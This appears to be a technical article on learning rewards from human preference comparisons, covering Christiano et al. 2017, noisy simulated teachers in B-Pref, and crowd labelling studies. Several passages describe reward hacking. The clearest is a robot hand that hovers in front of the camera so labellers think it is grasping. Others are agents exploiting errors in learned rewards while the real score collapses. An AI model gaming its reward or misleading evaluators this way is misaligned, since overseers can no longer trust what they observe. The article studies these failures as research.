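The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots, which is 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task, and about 1.7 seconds for the games. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Very short clips saved little time, because people needed a moment to work out what was happening. The team therefore chose the shortest length at which judging time increased linearly with clip length. It collected roughly 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, who had asked people about complete attempts, and used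 less than ten times as much human time.

The team asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. To test whether scores would work better if consistency weren't a problem, the team also had the oracle report the total reward of each clip and trained the reward model to predict that number. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though a score contains more information. Christiano and colleagues think this is because rewards vary so much in size that the numbers are hard to fit. In the games, where they had limited all rewards to between −1 and 1, neither kind of label was consistently better.

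### Choosing what to ask, and when

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models at once and averaged their outputs. Each model learned from its own random resample of the labels, so their predictions differed most where the labels did not determine the answer. To choose the next pairs for people to compare, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which the three predictions varied most.

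This method didn't always help. On some tasks the agent did worse than with randomly chosen pairs, and the team itself called the method a crude approximation. Several of the same researchers went back to random pairs in a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), because the ensemble slowed training without improving the results.

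The timing of the labels turned out to matter more. For the robots, a quarter of the labels came from clips of an untrained agent. After that, the labelling rate was proportional to

$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T + 2\times10^6},$$

where $T$ is the number of time steps so far. The rate halves by step 2 million and falls to a quarter by step 6 million. The reward model thus has plenty of labels at the start, when it knows nothing, and still gets some later on, when the agent does things that no early clip contains. For the games, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that a large stock of old clips couldn't drown out the new ones.

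### Results on robots and games

With 700 labels, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 labels from the oracle, they did slightly better than with the true reward. This is surprising, since all the information in the oracle's labels comes from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave points for any behavior that usually comes before a high reward.

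The games were harder. The table shows approximate scores with oracle labels and how the results compared with training on the game's own score. The scores come from a later list by Ibarz and colleagues, which leaves out Space Invaders.

| Game | 3,300 oracle labels | 5,500 oracle labels | Compared with training on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | equal or close |
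| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | close in the end, but slower |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | worse |
| Space Invaders | not listed | not listed | worse |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | hard to learn either way |

These labels were all correct, so wherever the agent fell short, something else must have been the cause, such as too few labels or the learning algorithm. The algorithm was clearly the cause in Enduro, a car racing game, because Ibarz and colleagues scored 1,400 with 3,400 oracle labels using a different algorithm, DQN.

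### A backflip without a formula

To show that the method doesn't need an existing reward function, the team also taught three new behaviours. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. A car in Enduro learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars for much of the race, though changes in the background confused it.

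Hopper gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience while learning to backflip, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The 900 pairs that the labeller compared add up to 45 minutes of video, so the labeller saw about 1% of what the robot did.

OpenAI also tried writing a reward for the backflip by hand, which took two hours. The result was

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05b),$$

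where $\omega$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ the height of the body, $p$ a measure of how hard the joints push in the direction they are moving, and $b$ the speed of backward travel. It worked, but OpenAI found the flip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons. The formula has no term for landing, for instance.

The backflip is the experiment's best-known result and one of its least controlled. Christiano and colleagues provided the labels for all three new behaviours themselves, knowing how the algorithm worked and what they wanted to see, and then judged the outcome by eye. The backflip shows that the method can work when experts provide the labels, but not how often it works or how well an outsider would do.

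### People and the oracle, task by task

On most of the robot tasks, people needed at most about twice as many labels as the oracle to get the same result, and sometimes no more. On Ant, a task with a four-legged walking robot, human labels worked significantly better than the oracle's.

In most of the games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues list human error, disagreements between contractors and uneven working hours as possible reasons for the gap. Uneven hours matter because labels that arrive together all describe the same stage of the agent's training. The two exceptions were Q\*bert and Enduro. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game can be confusing. In Enduro, human labels worked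 much better than oracle labels.

All of these comparisons between people and the oracle are shaky because each human result is a single run, while the oracle's results are averages over five runs for the robots and three for the games. Deep reinforcement learning can give quite different results from one run to the next, so a moderate gap between a person and the oracle on any one task could be luck. On two robot tasks, Reacher and Half-Cheetah, one of the authors did the labelling because time was short.

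Human labels can work better than error-free oracle labels when the ground-truth reward is a poor guide for an untrained agent. In Enduro, an agent that presses buttons at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score or from oracle labels based on it. The contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the car made progress towards passing another. Their labels therefore rewarded partial progress, a form of the reward shaping that engineers use when they write rewards by hand.

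On Ant, at least part of the credit belongs to the researcher who wrote the instructions, which told the contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The ground-truth reward contained a similar bonus, but it was less effective. In Enduro, the human advantage also depended on the learning algorithm. The agent trained on human labels did about as well as DQN does when it trains on the game's score, so the contractors' labels mainly made up for the weak exploration of the algorithm the team had chosen.

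Human hints lack the guarantee that potential-based shaping offers, and they can backfire. In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, the labeller for Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit.

### Allowing for wrong answers

Christiano and colleagues didn't expect their contractors to be right every time. As the first section mentioned, they assumed that a person answers at random in 10% of cases. If $P$ is the usual Bradley–Terry probability of the teacher's choice, the corrected probability is

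$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05.$$

The 2017 model includes a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Half of random answers are right by luck, so the assumed error rate is 5% on even the easiest pair. Ibarz and colleagues, who used the same correction, found that their human labellers made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time, so the assumption was realistic, if slightly optimistic.

To see what the correction does to a single wrong label, let $\Delta$ be the gap by which the reward model puts the rejected clip above the preferred one. The loss on that label is

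$$-\log\left(0.05 + \frac{0.9}{1 + e^{\Delta}}\right).$$

As $\Delta$ grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches $-\log 0.05$, which explains the ceiling of just under 3. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ shows how hard the label pulls on the reward model:

| Gap against the label | Loss, plain | Loss, corrected | Pull, plain | Pull, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
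| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

The change in the gradient matters more than the cap on the loss. At a predicted reward gap of 5, a contradicting label now produces a gradient about 17 times as large as an agreeing one does, instead of nearly 150 times, and the ratio can never exceed 0.95/0.05, or 19.

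Suppose 100 people label the same easy pair and five of them press the wrong key. The plain formula fits these answers best with a reward gap of $\log(95/5)$, or about 2.94, as if the two clips were fairly close in quality. The corrected formula allows for five mistakes in 100 however easy the pair is, so those mistakes no longer keep the estimated gap small.

The correction slows recovery from confident mistakes, as does the bounded loss of Muslimani and colleagues. It also assumes that random answers are equally common on every pair. That fits a slip of the finger, but not a labeller who repeatedly misreads the same kind of Q\*bert clip.

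### When the agent exploits the learned reward

Correct labels don't guarantee a good reward model either. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training. The labels came from the oracle, so they were all correct. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves over and over.

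An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely scores, so its clips probably contained many examples of losing a point and few of winning one. The reward model learned to penalize losing points but not to reward winning them. This made no difference while the agent played badly, but once it could return every ball, it needed a reward for scoring.

An agent can also exploit errors in a learned reward. The reward model, a neural network, will overrate some behaviour that was rare or absent in its training clips. The agent's learning algorithm searches for behaviour with high predicted reward, so it tends to find these errors. If the teacher is still labelling, the overrated behaviour soon appears in the clips, the teacher prefers something else, and the predicted reward for that behaviour drops. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*,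 give this as a main reason to keep collecting labels during training, but they also write that the exploitation of learned rewards is possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run on each of nine games, froze it so that it learned from no new labels, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

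McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same problem on Half-Cheetah. They trained the first agent for between 1 and 8 million steps, keeping the number of labels fixed. With more training, the first agent ran better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model did worse. A well-trained agent produces mostly clips of good running, so the labels contain little about how to get from stumbling to running, which a new agent needs to learn.

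In a small grid world, McKinney and colleagues prevented the failures by averaging five reward models. A single network sometimes gave a very high reward to a part of the grid that the first agent had rarely visited. Five networks seldom make the same mistake in the same place, so their average was flatter. Preventing such errors may be a better reason to use an ensemble than choosing which questions to ask, though a result from a grid world is limited evidence.

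Counting how many held-out labelled pairs a reward model predicts correctly, before an agent trains on it, can mislead, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. If the error is small enough, the trained policy is guaranteed to be close to the best one. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of data for which the policy can still be very bad, mainly because it moves away from the behaviour in the data.

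*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports an example with human labels, in which a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. The starting policy, which copied demonstrations, succeeded in all ten runs. The arm then used a planner that tried 256 variations of the policy's plan at every step and favoured those with the highest predicted reward. The reward model came from 300 pairs that one author had labelled without knowing the true ranking. When the author had a preference, it was correct 97.6% of the time, and the reward model correctly predicted 97% of the held-back labels. When the planner searched hard for high predicted reward, the arm failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs. In recorded runs, it pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

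The few wrong labels did not cause the failure. In 55 of the 300 pairs, the author couldn't tell which clip was better. When Bakshi and Bose gave the reward model the true order of all 300 pairs, the arm opened the drawer in six out of ten runs. When they gave it the true order of only the other 245, the arm never opened the drawer. An oracle can order such pairs however small the difference, so a test with oracle labels can hide a weakness that appears when a person can't tell which clip is better. The experiment covers few tasks and two labellers, both of them authors, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

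Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more than any other remedy tried, in line with the 2017 advice to keep collecting labels. Under hard search, the average return was 504 when all 500 simulated labels came from older data, and 834 when half came from the planner's own attempts.

However, fresh labels only help if the labellers can see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The labellers mistook this for grasping and preferred those clips, and more labels from the same camera would have reinforced the behaviour. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the labellers could judge how far away the hand was.

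## Simulated teachers that make mistakes

After 2017, researchers mostly tried to make preference-based learning work with fewer labels. According to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most of that work assumed a perfect scripted teacher, so it couldn't show how well an algorithm learns when some labels are wrong. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, made this easy to test. It combines four tasks, a scripted teacher with adjustable faults, and ready-to-run versions of two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO.

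### PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel, three of the four B-Pref researchers, had published *PEBBLE* earlier the same year (2021). It kept the loop of the 2017 method but changed how the agent gathers and uses its experience. Many later studies build on PEBBLE. For example, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) still uses it as the basis of its experiments.

An untrained robot only twitches, and a teacher who compares two clips of twitching can't convey much. PEBBLE therefore begins with 10,000 steps of exploration without any labels. During this phase, the agent gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar states,

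$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among all the states the agent has stored. A robot that keeps lying on its back earns very little, because it has many similar states in store. By the time the teacher sees the first clips, they show a variety of movements.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn from each batch of experience and then discard it, because these cope better with a changing reward. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores every step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so each step can contribute to many updates.

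Stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes. For example, an early reward model may have given 0.3 to a step in which the robot topples over, while the current model would give it −0.5. An agent trained on both old and new rewards would be learning from several reward functions at once. PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating the reward of every stored step each time the reward model is updated.

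With 1,400 labels on Quadruped, a four-legged walking robot, relabelling greatly improved performance, and exploration improved it further. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 oracle labels matched SAC trained on the true reward.

Lee and colleagues also ran some small tests with themselves as teachers. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 labels, compared with 900 in the 2017 experiment, though again only the researchers judged the result. In another test, an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward for Walker, a two-legged robot, got the maximum score while walking on one leg. Teaching the robot to use both legs took 200 human labels. An oracle for Walker computes its labels from that same reward, so even its error-free labels don't fully reflect what people mean by walking.

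PrefPPO is the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, PPO, which doesn't reuse old experience. Lee and colleagues gave it PEBBLE's exploration phase to make the comparison fair.

### Two walking robots and a robot arm

The four tasks come from two collections of simulated tasks that robot-learning researchers often use. The DeepMind Control Suite contains simple bodies that have to balance, walk or run. B-Pref takes two of them, Walker and Quadruped, which both have to walk. Meta-world contains tasks for a robot arm. In Button Press, the arm has to press a button, and in Sweep Into, it has to push a small object into a hole.

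The agents receive exact readings of positions and joint angles instead of images. The teacher compares clips of 50 steps for the walking robots and 25 for the arm. The budget is 500 to 2,000 labels for walking and 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm. For the arm, Lee and colleagues measure the agent's success rate instead of its return.

### How the scripted teacher answers

The scripted teacher in B-Pref is a short program that goes through the same steps for every pair of clips:

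1. **Skip.** If both returns are below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it gives no label, like a person who sees nothing worth encouraging in either clip.
2. **Declare a tie.** If the two returns differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it gives the label (0.5, 0.5).
3. **Choose.** Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with the probability given below.
4. **Slip.** With probability $\epsilon$, it reverses the choice it has just made.

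The probability in step 3 is a Bradley–Terry formula with two additions:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G^1-G^2)}}, \qquad G^i = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s^i_t,a^i_t).$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a clip, and the constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, at $\beta = 1$ it follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it becomes an oracle.

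The factor $\gamma$ makes the teacher short-sighted by giving less weight to earlier rewards, as if the teacher mainly remembered how the clip ended. An ordinary discount gives less weight to later rewards instead. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry more than half of the total weight.

Reward scales differ between tasks, so fixed thresholds would be too strict in some and too lax in others. Lee and colleagues set both thresholds to 10% of what the current agent earns in an average clip. If the agent earns 400 points in an attempt of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip is worth 20 points and the threshold is 2. Both thresholds therefore rise as the agent improves.

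### Six answers to one question

B-Pref's six teachers are an oracle and five variants of it, each with one setting changed. Suppose they all compare the same two clips of Quadruped, with made-up rewards. In clip 1, the robot walks for 25 steps, earning 0.4 per step, then stumbles for 25 steps, earning 0.04 per step, for a return of 11. In clip 2, it lies still for 25 steps, earning nothing, then walks for 25 steps, earning 0.4 per step, for a return of 10. The threshold is 2, as above.

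| Teacher | Changed setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | clip 1 |
| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | clip 1 with probability 0.73, clip 2 with 0.27 |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | clip 1 with probability 0.9, clip 2 with 0.1 |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} = 2$ | clip 1, because its return is above 2 |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} = 2$ | a tie, because the returns differ by only 1 |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | clip 2, because its weighted return is 3.7 against 0.6 |

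(The supplement to B-Pref gives $\epsilon$ as 0 for Mistake. This must be a misprint, because it would make Mistake an oracle.)

Stoc is wrong more often than Mistake on this pair. But if clip 2 had a return of 1 instead of 10, Stoc would choose it only about once in 22,000 comparisons, while Mistake would still choose it once in ten.

Stoc's error rate also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would give the original pair returns of 110 and 100, and Stoc would almost never label it wrongly. Scores obtained with Stoc on different tasks therefore reflect different amounts of error. Mistake has the same error rate on every task, which may be one reason later researchers often used it to test methods for handling wrong labels. Those tests therefore left out errors that depend on what the clips contain.

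Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps none of their simulated teachers models a person exactly. Researchers can change one setting at a time to measure the effect of each fault separately, or combine several faults in the same program.

### Results by teacher

Lee and colleagues found that both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. They published the scores only as charts. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reran the experiments with B-Pref's code, as a baseline for their own method, and reported the numbers in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. The table shows their results for the largest label budget on each task, averaged over ten runs.

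| Task and labels | Algorithm | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Stoc | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| | PrefPPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 0.94 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| | PrefPPO | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| Button Press, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
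| | PrefPPO | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Sweep Into, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| | PrefPPO | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Each number is an agent's performance divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training. An agent that learns slowly therefore gets a low score even if it ends up just as good. The baseline is probably PPO for PrefPPO and SAC for PEBBLE, so comparing teachers within a row is safer than comparing the two algorithms.

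PEBBLE scored lowest with the Mistake teacher on all four tasks, but the size of the drop varied widely. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered its score relative to the oracle by 11% on Walker, 21% on Button Press, 41% on Quadruped and 51% on Sweep Into. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites B-Pref as evidence that a 10% error rate can degrade performance dramatically. That description fits Quadruped and Sweep Into but overstates the loss on Walker.

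Stoc was nearly as harmful as Mistake for PEBBLE on Quadruped but did little or no harm on Button Press. Short-sightedness did little harm on any task, even though a myopic teacher can systematically choose the wrong clip, as in the example above. This may be because walking is repetitive, so a clip that ends well has usually gone well throughout.

### When a tie is better than a correct answer

On Quadruped, PEBBLE did better with Equal than with the oracle, although Equal's labels contain less information about which clip is better. The difference between 1.1 and 0.94 isn't large compared with the variation between runs, but in Metcalf and colleagues' results Equal also beat the oracle at all five smaller budgets, from 50 to 1,000 labels. Lee and colleagues also saw Equal do better than the oracle on Quadruped in their own experiments.

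A likely reason is that the oracle's labels exaggerate small differences. When two clips are almost equally good, the oracle's preference still trains the reward model to separate them, while a tie trains it to give them the same return. A tie therefore carries some information about the size of the difference, which the other labels lack. Neither group tested this explanation.

The case for Skip is weaker. Its advantage on Quadruped, 1.0 against 0.94, is well within the variation between runs. Even a real advantage would be hard to interpret, because descriptions of this teacher differ. In B-Pref's code, Skip drops pairs in which both clips are poor. In discussing their results, Lee and colleagues write that it drops pairs with similar behaviour, and Metcalf and colleagues say it drops a random 10%.

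Leaving close pairs undecided can also do harm. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening experiment, the arm succeeded in some runs only when the reward model had the true order of the pairs that the labeller couldn't decide.

Close pairs are common in these experiments because of how the program selects pairs. Lee and colleagues compared several selection methods on Quadruped. The best methods favoured pairs on which the reward model was uncertain, and they also led to more ties from the Equal teacher than random selection did. Stoc errs mostly on close pairs, so it should make more errors under these methods, which could help explain its poor result with PEBBLE on Quadruped. However, PrefPPO also favoured uncertain pairs, and it performed no worse with Stoc.

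### Why a tenth of the labels can matter so much

A 10% error rate would be easy to deal with if the teacher answered each question many times. Let $q$ be the probability that the teacher would prefer clip 1 without any reversals. If the program then reverses a share $\epsilon$ of all answers, the probability of a label for clip 1 becomes

$$q' = (1-\epsilon)\,q + \epsilon\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\epsilon)\left(q - \tfrac12\right).$$

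As long as $\epsilon$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\epsilon$ is positive, and $q'$ is on the same side of one half as $q$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $q'$ is a fifth closer to one half than $q$ is. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals $q'$, so with unlimited labels, a model that could fit every pair separately would rank every pair correctly.

A reward model can't fit every pair of clips separately, because it has to give each clip a single return. According to *Residual Reward Models* (2025), no reward function can explain the labels of a teacher that errs equally often on easy and hard pairs. Suppose, for example, that clip A is better than B, and B is better than C. The Mistake teacher prefers the better clip 90% of the time in all three pairs, which corresponds to a gap in return of $\log 9$, or 2.2, for each pair. But if A is 2.2 above B and B is 2.2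 above C, then A must be 4.4 above C. The reward model has to compromise, which can change how it weighs one goal against another. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes formal proofs of convergence with noisy labels as an open problem throughout the field.

Real experiments also have a limited number of labels. With 2,000 labels and the Mistake teacher, about 200 are wrong, and the teacher usually sees each pair only once, so a majority vote can't correct the errors. Only correct labels on similar pairs can counteract them. B-Pref's reward model consists of three networks, each with more than 130,000 weights, which is enough to memorise 2,000 labels, right or wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise errors later, a tendency that several methods use to find wrong labels. How far memorisation explains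 the results on Quadruped is conjecture.

Wrong labels can also affect what the agent does next. A robot trained on a distorted reward goes to different places and collects different clips, which the teacher then labels, again with errors. Mislabelled photos don't change which photos an image classifier sees next. On Quadruped, the teacher answers 200 questions every 30,000 steps, so it has given all 2,000 labels after about 300,000 steps. Metcalf and colleagues trained Quadruped for a million steps, so for most of the training there were no new labels to correct the reward model.

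Cheng and colleagues found that with 30% of the labels wrong, agents' performance on Walker and Quadruped fell sharply when they moved from exploration to training on the learned reward. PEBBLE keeps the policy from the exploration phase but resets the network that estimates long-term returns. Cheng and colleagues think the new network learns bad estimates from the distorted reward, and the policy then loses what it had gained. In support of this explanation, the drop was smaller when they trained the reward model during exploration and kept both networks.

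If a shortage of labels were the whole explanation, errors should do less harm as the budget grows. The results of Metcalf and colleagues on Quadruped don't fit this:

| Labels | PEBBLE, Oracle | PEBBLE, Mistake | PrefPPO, Oracle | PrefPPO, Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
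| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.89 |

On Quadruped, PEBBLE does poorly with 50 labels whether or not they contain errors. With more labels, the agent trained by the oracle teacher improves a lot, while the agent trained by the Mistake teacher barely improves after the first 500. Button Press better fits the explanation that errors do more harm when labels are scarce, since they lowered the score by 43% with 2,500 labels and by 21% with 20,000. Even 2,000 labels may be too few for Quadruped, and the gap might close with many more.

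PrefPPO lost almost nothing with 500 or 1,000 labels, although the share of wrong labels was the same. The harm must therefore depend partly on the learning algorithm. PEBBLE's relabelling may be one cause, because each time the reward model changes, its errors spread to all the stored experience, whereas PrefPPO keeps no such store. This is only a guess, since the two algorithms also differ in other ways and PrefPPO's results varied widely between runs.

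Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. It made little difference on Walker with 500 labels from the Mistake teacher. They describe the method as following Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 correction changes the predicted probability instead of the label. At a gap of 5, the 2017 correction reduces the pull of a wrong label from 0.99 to 0.11, while label smoothing reduces it only to 0.94. The poor result for label smoothing is therefore little evidence against the 2017 correction.

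## How people's labels differ from an oracle's

B-Pref's simulated teachers are based on guesses about the mistakes people make when labelling. To check such guesses, researchers have to show the same pairs of clips to people and to an oracle. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) did this with 2,033 people from 46 countries, who gave about 280,000 answers.

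### A crowd labels Walker

The robot, Walker, had to learn to stand, walk and run as separate tasks. The learning algorithm was PEBBLE, with an addition from the group's earlier work that also trains the reward model to capture how the robot moves. Each agent received 1,000 labels in ten rounds, the last of which came 190,000 steps into a 500,000-step training run.

In every round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs. They read a description of the task, then chose the better clip, called it a tie or said they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, and the reward model trained on 100 of the labelled pairs.

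No agent had received any labels before the first round, so all the agents had behaved identically, and the crowd and the oracle could judge the same clips. The scores in the table are fractions of the reward collected by an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round labels that match the oracle's | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after one round, crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
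| Score after one round, oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Score after the last round, crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Score after the last round, oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The crowd's error rate was lower than the rate of these mismatches, because some of them were ties. The oracle never declared a tie, so every tie the crowd declared counted as a mismatch, even though it didn't reverse the oracle's label.

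After one round, the agents trained on the crowd's labels did better on all three tasks than those trained on the oracle's. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the ties, an explanation that would fit the good results of B-Pref's Equal teacher on Quadruped. The two groups then performed about equally well until the labels ran out, when the crowd's agents fell behind, especially at standing.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people become less able to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the goal, but the evidence is mixed. The crowd's labels matched the oracle's less often in the last two rounds on Walk, but the match improved slightly on Stand, where the final gap was largest.

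The scoring also favours the oracle, because the same reward produces the oracle's labels and scores the agents. An agent loses points if it stands the way people like but not the way the benchmark's author defined standing. The benchmark's reward for walking gave the maximum score to a robot on one leg. It also gave a fairly high score to the agent that had learned to walk from the crowd's labels, although the published frames show this agent running, with both feet off the ground.

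Metcalf and colleagues trained only one algorithm, so their experiment cannot show whether human labels would change the ranking of algorithms. They expect conclusions from oracle tests to hold for human labels until the final round of labels. That is plausible for one algorithm's early progress, but a ranking requires at least two algorithms trained on human labels. The ranking could well change, because in the B-Pref results for Quadruped, reversing a tenth of the labels reduced PEBBLE's performance far more than PrefPPO's.

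### Judging rewards or decisions

The oracle adds up the rewards within a clip, and researchers usually assume that people do something similar. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The oracle prefers the first car because it has lost no points yet, but most people would prefer the second.

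The shortfall is called regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that an agent could still get from state $s$. When every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

The regret model replaces the return in the Bradley–Terry formula with negative regret, so it predicts that people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

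This example uses the rewards from the delivery game in which Knox and colleagues tested the idea. A van moves one cell at a time. It loses 1 point for each cell of plain road and 2 for each cell of brick road, and it earns 50 for reaching the destination. Suppose the van is at a junction on a plain road. A brick road leads to the destination in five moves, and the plain road leads to a dead end. In clip A, the van makes the first three moves along the brick road. In clip B, it drives three cells into the dead end.

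| | Clip A, towards the destination | Clip B, into the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Best return from the start | 42 | 42 |
| Reward during the clip | −6 | −3 |
| Best return from the end | 48 | 39 |
| Regret | 0 | 6 |

A careful person who knows the map picks clip A. The oracle picks clip B because B's −3 is higher than A's −6, so the person's label counts as an error. Taking more care would not change the label, since the person would give the same answer every time.

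To see which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers the game, with the rewards expressed in dollars, and let them drive the van. They then collected 1,812 comparisons from the 50 people who passed their checks. On comparisons held back from fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Regret was clearly better, but a loss of 0.57 still means that it typically gave people's answers a probability of only about 57%. (Ties account for part of this, because a tie adds at least 0.69 to the loss under either model.)

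The regret model needs a teacher who can recognise the best behaviour, which a beginner watching chess can't do. Knox and colleagues made the delivery game hard enough that people often couldn't work out the best route, and the regret model still predicted their answers better. But the game only involved moving a van around a grid, with no random outcomes, which is much simpler than controlling a robot with dozens of joints.

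A person who judges by regret can still teach the right behaviour to an ordinary reward model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) takes up this case, where "optimal advantage" is the technical name for the negative regret of a single step. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ it is

$$r + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential and no discount. A reward model that fits such labels perfectly therefore learns a shaped version of the true reward, with the same optimal policies. In the example, each move along the brick road would earn 0 and each move into the dead end would earn −2. An untrained agent would find this more helpful than the original reward, which penalizes the brick road more than the dead end. This might help explain why the crowd's labels worked so well early in training, though nobody has tested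 it on Walker.

The equivalence doesn't always hold, because comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to every step's reward. If the reward model adds 2 points to every step, a move into the dead end earns 0 and the move back out earns 2. A van that goes straight to the destination collects 10 points in five moves, so one that keeps driving in and out of the dead end eventually collects more. Knox and colleagues found that summed-reward learning failed badly in their grid worlds unless they corrected for this. In Walker, all attempts have the same length, so an added constant makes no difference.

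### Slips, hidden information, readings and goals

A person's label can differ from the oracle's because the person made a mistake, saw a clip that left out something important, understood the task differently, or wanted something else.

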